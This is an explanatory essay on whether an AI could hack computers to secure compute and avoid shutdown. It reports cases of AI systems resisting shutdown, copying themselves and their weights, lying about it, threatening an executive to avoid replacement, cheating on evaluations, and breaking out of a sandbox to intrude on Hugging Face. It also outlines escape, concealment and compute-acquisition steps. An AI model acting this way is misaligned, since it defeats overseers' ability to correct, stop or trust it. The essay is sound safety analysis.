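# How plausible is an AI that hacks computers to secure compute and avoid shutdown?

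## The scenario and the steps it depends on

One of the oldest concerns in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how people can prevent it, is a system that nobody can switch off. In the hacking scenario, an AI system breaks into other people's computers, runs copies of itself on them, and keeps running after its developer has tried to shut it down. The general fear predates the technology. In a 1951 speech, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that intelligent machinery could one day take control of society, according to the CBS News article *Could AI really take over the internet?* (September 2026).

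The general press began covering the hacking version of this scenario in the summer of 2026, after AI systems from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Reporters began to write about AI "going rogue", which The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) explains as an AI system acting beyond its assigned task. Most of the incidents that fit this broad definition fall far short of a system that nobody can stop.

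### The warning, and what it claims

The best-known statement of the scenario comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down, and gave the Hugging Face intrusion as one of his two reasons. He worries that within "6–12 months" a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", which is a network of hijacked computers controlled by whoever hijacked them. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

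The sentence is narrower than many retellings of it. Amodei describes what a swarm could be capable of if it had greater capabilities than the one that attacked Hugging Face and about the same degree of misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. The period he gives is March to September 2027. The sentence is also broader than the retellings in one way, since he writes "entire internet" rather than a large part of it. The warning does not mention shutdown, though the word "persistent" comes closest.

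He also doesn't say what a takeover would consist of. Several of the security professionals whose reactions Sabin (2026) collected in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* raised this problem. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and said the useful question is what "take over" means operationally. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown the steps between the concept and reality. Others thought the size of the claim hardly mattered. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly agreed that the industry should slow its pace, but his reply,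 as Franzen (2026) quotes it in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, doesn't mention the botnet forecast.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described the steps in more detail to the Associated Press, whose story also appeared as Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. In his account, an AI system willing to bend rules contacts a company that rents out computing power and finds a way to run there, on hardware that its developer does not control. Either the system pays for the service itself, or the people paying do not know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he said. The system could then spread by hacking more hardware or by getting money such as Bitcoin.

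The first step Aguirre describes may not involve hacking, since an AI with money could rent outside compute. The scenario's plausibility therefore depends partly on whether breaking into computers is a better way to get compute than paying for it.

### Where a model runs

Most people who use an AI model don't have a copy of it. When someone types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, the text goes to a data centre, where processors run the model and send back the answer. Engineers call this a hosted model. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, owns the machines and can refuse any request.

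The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running the model to produce output is called inference. Inference requires compute, meaning processors, mainly graphics processors (GPUs), and the memory and power they need. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish their weights and cannot recall these open-weight models afterward. Others keep theirs as trade secrets.

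A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need thirteen of them. An ordinary office computer has nowhere near that much GPU memory. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) that the best current models need massive data centres just to run. That describes a service with millions of users better than a single copy. On these figures, one copy would fit on two servers with eight GPUs each, but such servers are scarce and expensive compared with the home routers and cameras that make up ordinary botnets.

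Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human intervention, as described in The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. It browses, writes code, opens email and operates other software. The agent runs in a loop. A control program sends the model a description of the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, and the model outputs an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the task and updated record back to the model.

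An agent has two parts, the model and the control program, and they often run on different machines. When an agent breaks into a distant server, it sends commands there while the model's weights stay in their original data centre. The botnet in Amodei's warning could therefore take two forms. The hijacked machines might carry out commands from a model running elsewhere, or some of them might hold the weights and run the model themselves. The first form needs little from each machine but works only while the central model keeps running.

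Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a similar point to Sabin. A traditional botnet costs its operator almost nothing to keep going, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and compute for as long as it runs. The host of a commercial model can watch the activity and cut it off. An open-weight model has no such central point of control, but somebody still has to pay for the processors. Lee called this dependence a "leash" that defenders have never had on a botnet. His argument is strong for a swarm that runs on one company's servers or on rented machines, but weaker for one that steals its compute, because then the victim pays.

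Finally, an intruder can use credentials, the passwords, keys and digital tokens that show a user is allowed access. An intruder with a valid credential doesn't need a flaw in the software. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* reports that AI agents are very good at finding credentials that people accidentally leave exposed online. It adds that nobody is sure whether the models find them during the task or learned them in training.

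### Three things that "shutdown" can mean

The scenario has an AI system avoid shutdown, and the word covers three actions of very different difficulty.

The mildest kind of shutdown stops one process. An operator ends the control program or blocks its requests, and that agent halts. The model itself is unaffected and may still be serving thousands of other users. An agent that has hacked into one other machine could easily get around this kind of shutdown by starting a second control program there and sending requests to the same hosted model. It wouldn't need to steal weights or find GPUs. But the developer can still stop the agent by refusing its requests, if it can identify them.

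A developer can also withdraw a model from service for everyone. Every control program that depends on the model then stops working, however many computers the agent has broken into. To get past this, a hacker (human or AI) has to break into the developer's own systems and keep the model running there unnoticed, or steal the weights and run them elsewhere. Both the systems and the weights are much better guarded than ordinary computers. But withdrawal means the developer loses its product for every customer, which may delay the decision.

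The third meaning is the removal of every copy. While the weights are only on the developer's machines, this requires deleting files and backups. After an exfiltration (the theft of the weights), it also requires searching other people's hardware, often in other countries, and it fails if a single copy is missed. For an open-weight model, removing every copy is already impossible, even without any hacking. But a copy on a disk does nothing until someone or something gives it compute, so an AI system with open weights would hack to get processors to run on, not to keep its weights from being deleted.

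Aguirre's line "They can't unplug you" is true of the developer once the model runs on somebody else's GPUs, but the owner of those GPUs can still unplug it at any time. In his account, the system is protected because the owner doesn't know it is running there.

### Breaking in, breaking out, and the two that have not happened

News reports have used "escape" and "rogue" for very different kinds of events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, October 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. It uses the Hugging Face attack as its running example. Sourbut writes that the first two types have happened, while the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

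Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone's system, by technical means or by trickery. Sourbut treats it as a problem that long predates AI and is large but mostly manageable. He puts the cost of criminal break-ins at trillions of dollars a year worldwide. Breaking out is leaving the sandbox, the closed environment in which a system's operators meant to keep it. An agent can break in without breaking out. Mint notes that in many of the 2026 incidents the testers had given the models internet access, so the models had no barrier to get past. In the Hugging Face case, however, OpenAI's model hacked its way out of a sandbox that had no direct access to the internet.

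Aguirre describes a literal full escape, in which the model itself runs where its developer cannot stop it. A sandbox breakout is much smaller, because the model still runs on the developer's processors. "Insider infiltration" refers to a different danger, an AI system that works against an organisation from a trusted position inside it. Such a system might not need to break in, since the organisation would already have given it credentials. This concern is most obvious at AI companies, because their own agents work close to the model weights.

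The scenario requires full escape, one of the two types that Sourbut still considers hypothetical. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, is consistent with this. According to The Korea Times's summary, it found that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report came out in February, before the summer's intrusions, so it covers an earlier generation of models.

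### Six steps

Taken apart, the scenario requires six things.

1. **Motive.** Something has to make the system act to keep running or to gain compute. A wish to live is unnecessary; a task that shutdown would interrupt might do. Sceptics doubt that the 2026 incidents show even this much. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told the Associated Press, in the story that Gulf News carried, that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", in sandboxes with extremely lax security.
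2. **Intrusion.** The system has to get into computers that it has no right to use, and into the kind that serve its purpose.
3. **Escape from the developer.** The model, and not just its commands, has to run beyond the developer's reach. For a model with secret weights this means exfiltration. An open-weight model that someone already runs at home starts with this step behind it.
4. **Compute.** The copy needs enough suitable processors for as long as it means to operate. Lee's and Thickstun's objections both belong here.
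5. **Concealment.** The developer, the owners of the machines and the security industry all have to miss what is going on, at least until the system has spread widely enough that discovery no longer ends it.
6. **Survival of the response.** Once defenders do notice, they disconnect machines, close accounts, repair flaws and share what they know. Some copies have to outlast all of that, and keep finding new compute.

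Notch complained to Sabin that the warning skips these intermediate steps. Listing them only partly addresses his complaint, and it also makes it tempting to give each step a modest probability, multiply, and conclude that the overall probability is tiny.

### Why the probabilities do not simply multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives the probability that all of them succeed only if each probability assumes that every earlier step has succeeded. The factors are the probability of motive, the probability of intrusion given motive, the probability of escape given motive and intrusion, and so on. The probability that today's typical AI system could hide is a different quantity, because it doesn't assume that the system has completed the earlier steps.

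An invented example, using the five steps other than motive, shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the next generation of systems is strong and passes each step nine times in ten. Otherwise the systems are weak and pass each step one time in ten. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 30% chance of success, and multiplying those averages gives a 0.24% chance of passing all five. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately and gives 0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵, or about 14.8%, which is some sixty times higher.

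The gap arises because each success is evidence about the system. A system that has managed the intrusion is probably a strong one, so its chance of success rises from 30% at the first step to 70% at the second, 87% at the third and about 90% at the fourth. Real steps probably have this structure to some degree. The skill needed to break into a company's servers also helps in finding the weights on them and in noticing what the company's monitoring records. Sometimes a single event covers several steps. If an agent obtained a credential for a firm's cloud account, it would, like Aguirre's unnoticed tenant, have an intrusion, a supply of GPUs and some cover, because its work would appear on a legitimate customer's bill.

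Success at one step can also make a later step less likely. A system that takes a great deal of compute is easier to find, and a conspicuous intrusion alerts defenders before the later steps begin. In these cases, the conditional probability of the later step may be lower than the estimate someone would give for that step alone.

There are other routes besides the listed steps. A system that rents its processors doesn't need to hack into computers, and a criminal who deliberately releases an open-weight model supplies the motive and removes the need for escape. Each route has its own chain of conditional probabilities, and the chance that at least one route succeeds is higher than the chance that any particular one does. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success, since a swarm can try a step many times and needs to succeed only once.

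## Whether an AI would hack to keep itself running

An AI system that can break into computers may have no reason to do so. The main theoretical argument that it would have a reason is that staying on helps with almost any long-term goal, since a system that is off can't book flights, run a company or prove theorems. A system that pursues such a goal competently will therefore tend to protect its ability to keep running, even if it has no fear of death. Philosophers call staying on an "instrumental" goal because it is useful for reaching other goals. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2008.

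Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays out the argument in steps. Self-preservation improves an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, and avoiding shutdown is one way to do that. The first step is hard to deny, but the second is weaker because the drawbacks of preserving itself can outweigh the benefits to the agent.

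### When resistance pays

Suppose an agent estimates that an attempt to resist shutdown would succeed with probability s. Let V stand for how well the agent's goal turns out in each case: if it keeps running, if someone catches it resisting, and if it complies. Resistance pays when

s·V(running) + (1 − s)·V(caught) > V(complying)

Suppose an agent is partway through a job that would be worth 1 if finished, and the part already done is worth 0.3. If the agent resists shutdown and fails, its operators throw the work away, which is worth 0. The expected value of resisting is then s, the probability that it succeeds, so resisting is the better choice when s is above 0.3. If getting caught were bad for the goal, say −1, s would have to be above 0.65. If another system would take over the job and do it almost as well, so that complying is worth 0.95, resisting would be the better choice only when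 it was nearly certain to work.

The meaning of s depends on what the agent is trying to do. If it needs another hour to finish a job, s is the chance of staying on for that hour. For an agent that aims to keep running on other people's computers, s is the chance that it can break in, escape, get compute, stay hidden and survive the response. The same agent could therefore have a good reason to stall for an hour but no reason to build a botnet. s also rises with skill, so under the inequality a system that complied while it was weak could start resisting once it is strong, even if its goals haven't changed. Because s is the agent's own estimate, an overconfident agent may try and fail.

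The inequality assumes that the agent ranks outcomes on one scale, holds its goals steady, thinks of resistance as an option and chooses by expected value. It also assumes that the agent places no value on obedience as such and learns nothing from the fact that someone wants it to stop. Thorstad's objections mostly concern these last two assumptions. Real systems may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and self-preservation can serve one goal while damaging the rest.

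The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024, which Thorstad examines. Thornley's agent can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat what he finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. People who order an emergency halt also usually have a reason, so an agent that cares about harm should lower its estimate of V(running) when it receives such an order.

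Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and his argument is strongest in that case. It is weaker for an agent that keeps itself running to finish a coding job, because there is no disaster for it to foresee.

A second formal argument, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), concerns what a system learns in training. Their model treats every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation, swapping the values it gives to being off and to a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the data just as well. This new function favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. The more states the agent can keep returning to, the smaller the share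 of reward functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He argues that training does shape behaviour in new situations, and that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Developers can also try to remove the motive through training. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents in grid games to have no preference between longer and shorter games, so that they have no reason to prolong a game. Thorstad objects that these agents collect fewer coins whenever a longer game would have let them collect more.

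### The maths quiz

Researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiments on shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen leading models maths problems, and a model fetched each new problem by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

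Instructions to comply with shutdown cut the rate of interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction left Grok 4 at 67%, and a prompt that put shutdown above every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Accounts of the tests differ on the highest rate. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials, with rates of up to 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere.

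Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, then rebuilt the test to find out why the models did this. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they concluded that the models had received two conflicting orders and couldn't tell which took priority. They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's because they counted anything other than immediately running the command that triggered shutdown as non-compliance.

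- With no warning in the instructions, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. In the others it mostly tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the scripts.
- When the instructions said that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, compliance rose to 84%.
- When they said that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained how to accept it, compliance reached 100%.
- It stayed at 100% when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one.

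With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each. In a control experiment, the researchers used the original instructions but sent the shutdown order after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run. This is the most informative result of the set, because a system that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist shutdown after the quiz.

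Another possible confounder is that Gemini took the shutdown message for part of the puzzle. Its written reasoning mentions this possibility in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89% of the much smaller number of non-compliant runs with one.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge limits to their critique. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well than theirs, even in the DeepMind version of the test, so compliance depended on wording that an ordinary user might not find. They argue that this test can't measure a mild preference for self-preservation, but they don't rule one out. They describe the danger as accident risk, in which unclear orders lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intends.

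### Repeats on the models of 2026

The quiz tested models that are now more than a year old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report the largest repeat on newer models. They inserted a shutdown request into the record of an agent's work and observed what the model did next. They used 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and 50 recorded sessions of real developers working with coding agents. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, this made 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

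Models rarely resisted shutdown. They failed to comply in 0.8% of the software-repair tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the tests on developer sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. But results were quite different in an earlier round, where the request arrived as plain text that the models could not verify. The table shows the rates on the command-line tasks. The last column shows how often a model wrongly stopped for a fake shutdown request hidden in a file or query result.

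| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, plain text | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

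Some apparent resistance is therefore doubt about who is asking. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop but none of the verifiable ones, and it was among the hardest models to stop with a fake request. This doubt helps protect an agent from an attacker who wants to halt it, but the agent may also ignore a real operator who types an unsigned "stop" in a hurry.

Doubt doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. In about a quarter of all non-compliant responses in these sessions, the model put the task first. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than defiance. One model, warned that its budget was nearly gone and told to terminate, took this as a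 reason to finish the repair quickly. A separate AI model assigned these labels based on what the agents wrote, and Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish motivation.

The tests differ too much from Palisade's for these rates to show a trend. The rates also measure only what a model does after a request arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would have scored as fully compliant. The setup blocked task commands and gave the models no shutdown mechanism to tamper with. The tests cover an operator stopping one process, and the typical failure was that the agent kept working, which is very different from breaking into another company's servers.

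### Copying under pressure

Other experiments tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) placed agents built on 21 models in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and removes copies of a program on demand. Each agent was itself a service on the cluster. In the first task, it had to keep its response times acceptable as requests piled up, and the instructions didn't mention copying. Over ten trials each, nearly all the models started extra copies, as a human engineer would, so the researchers also counted how often an agent made more copies than the job needed. Qwen 2.5 72B did so in every trial, making 66 copies in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did and made 20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half the models show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

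They then forbade the agents to use cluster resources, and in another version also told them that an agent that failed its task would be shut down and replaced. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 90% of trials without the ban, 20% with the ban, and 30% with both the ban and the threat. The researchers see the rise from 20% to 30% as a concerning sign that self-preservation can override rules, but with ten trials per condition, the difference is one trial. They also praise the Claude models for ceasing all replication under the ban, but their table shows that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so, while Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial.

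The second task put the agent's service under threat. An automated process kept removing copies to free up resources, and the agent could escape it by setting up a separate deployment. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been restrained in the first task, made too many copies in 90% of trials and set up a separate deployment in 40%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did each in 70%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same laboratory, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The instructions are identical and the figures nearly identical, except that two rows for one Qwen model are swapped. The report dates from February 2026, but the models in this test are from 2024 and 2025.

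The main reason to discount the result is the task instructions. They gave the agent the "primary mission" of keeping its service continuously available, and stated that it "must take appropriate measures" if copies began to disappear. An agent that made copies was therefore following orders, even if wastefully. It also already had permission to use the cluster, so it didn't have to break in. For closed models such as Claude, the agents copied only their control programs, not the weights, so the developer could still have cut off their access to the model. The experiment does show that a harmless-sounding order to keep a service running can lead an agent to work around a process that is shutting it down.

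The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models were improving at the skills needed for self-replication, but saw no evidence yet that they had attempted it spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said more broadly that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That broader statement is now out of date. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes a later incident report in which the institute describes an agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project during a cyber test. The agent deceived real people without authorisation, but the quoted passages don't describe an attempt to copy itself.

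### One task or a lasting wish to survive

In the Techdirt article, Glyn Moody argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully describes software as if it were a rebellious person. On this view, agents have no drive to survive and pursue the tasks people give them, sometimes by outrageous means. The intrusion at Hugging Face gives this view some support, since the agents there were looking for a way to cheat on their assigned tests.

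Salib (2025), in *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer*, accepts that AI systems may lack genuine goals but argues that it matters only whether they act as if they had them. A system built to maximise profit, for example, can't do so while it is off. He cites a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers gave a model the goal of spreading renewable energy, along with files revealing that its company planned to replace it with a model that served a different goal. In one run the model copied what it took to be its own weights to another server, then lied when a user asked about it. The models most prone to such scheming did it 10–15% of the time. Critics objected that the prompt had told the models that nothing else mattered. Without that line, the behaviour became less frequent but didn't disappear.

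The Apollo case is closer to the hacking scenario than the maths quiz is, and the motive in it came entirely from the assigned task. So the scenario can be dangerous even if the AI has no survival drive, though a survival drive would make the motive last longer. Resistance that serves one task should end when the task ends, or when someone makes clear that stopping takes priority. A lasting wish to survive would carry over from one task to the next and remain even when the agent had no task.

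The DeepMind control experiment fits the task explanation, but some other results fit it less well. In an Anthropic study, models threatened to expose an executive's affair to stop him from replacing them. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed out that most models did this even when they had no assigned goal and their successor had the same goals. By the inequality, such an agent has almost nothing to gain from preventing its replacement. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the setup. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects reports of models protecting other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive, which an agent's own unfinished task can't easily explain either.

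A cleaner test holds the task fixed and changes only whose survival is at stake. *Existential Indifference* describes one by Matteo Migliarini and colleagues (2026), in which a model judges a software upgrade, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. A model that exaggerates the costs of switching only when it faces replacement shows a bias towards itself. That would still be a finding about behaviour, and *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions about its own test that a preference for staying on doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

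In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one of its authors and a critic disagreed about how much the distinction matters. The author was much less worried about resistance that comes from a task, because developers can write limits into the instructions and models mostly follow them. The critic replied that a capable system would work out that staying on is useful whenever it received a new goal, and that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. The evidence on current models fits the author's position better, since clear and verifiable instructions removed nearly all the resistance in both the DeepMind and the 2026 tests. But those tests involved short jobs, and instructions can restrain an agent only if it gives them weight.

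The length of the agent's task matters more in this scenario than whether the agent wants to survive. An agent with an hour of work left gains little from a botnet that takes weeks to build. But if its assignment is open-ended, such as earning money or keeping a service available, it has a reason to keep running for as long as the assignment stands. A person could deliberately give it such an assignment.

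## Measured ability to break into computer systems

Most public evidence on how well AI agents hack comes from the companies that build the models and from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked this ability since 2023. Progress has been fast. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In December 2026, AISI reported that in every run they completed, two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network built to resist attack.

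Testers measure hacking ability with tasks built around a single flaw, with simulated networks, and with estimates of the length of task a model can handle. All three methods leave out things an intruder would face in a real network.

### Tasks built around a single flaw

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it finds the weakness and returns the text. AISI sorts these tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

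After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker still has to work out how to gain control through it, since the flaw may otherwise only crash the program. The public benchmark ExploitGym measures this second step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its 869 challenges, of which 502 come from ordinary programs, 181 from V8 (the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser) and 186 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To pass, it must run its own code on a remote machine, and there is no partial credit. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes, which testers count to measure how much work it has done).

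ExploitGym also uses an AI agent as a judge to check whether the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. Such checks matter because models often have a chance to cheat and some take it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations. AISI defines cheating as an action that serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. Cheating makes a benchmark score unreliable, but it is also evidence that an agent will attack something it has no permission to attack. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym at the time.

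A model can also score higher by remembering flaws from its training data. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known V8 flaws, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Astra had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control far more often than Sol did. It also discovered and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about, so it can't have remembered them from training.

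These tasks don't test whether an agent can move through a network. The agent is told that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, and it can stop after exploiting that flaw. A real intruder has to find the machines on a network, decide which ones matter, and combine several weaknesses to move between them.

### Simulated networks

AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whole attacks. In one, "The Last Ones", the model has to take over a corporate network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10.

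A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure didn't test its skill with industrial systems.

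In a long attack, a small gain in the reliability of each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of completing them all is p³². A model that finishes 30% of the time then has a p of about 96.3%, and one that finishes 60% of the time has a p of about 98.4%. So a model can double its rate of complete takeovers by cutting its failures from 3.7 to 1.6 per hundred steps. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. Ten attempts is also a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% after 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% after 6.

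AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize actions that would have set off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, each attempt stopped at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit.

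Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects arguments from sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. One argument was that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is evidence against Mythos being unique, but it doesn't show that either model is weak. AISI took the similarity as a sign that the gains in cyber capability were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

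### Task length and doubling times

AISI also converts results on its single-flaw tasks into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need, which may differ from the time the model takes. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection.

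In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. The UK government published that figure the following month. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

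The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any single model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also resembles the 4.2 months that AISI derives from the software-engineering results of METR, a research nonprofit. The tasks themselves are a bigger source of uncertainty:

- AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
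- Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can no longer reveal where its reliability begins to fall.
- AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable. The cap understates what the models can do, but without it they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

AISI doesn't offer the curve as a forecast. The horizon also excludes results from the ranges, because AISI had only two of them. A long horizon therefore means that a model can solve long, self-contained problems, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model can move through a network.

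### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AI companies also rate their own models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating, the first that OpenAI had given to any model.

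Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical in cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention, in many hardened real-world critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

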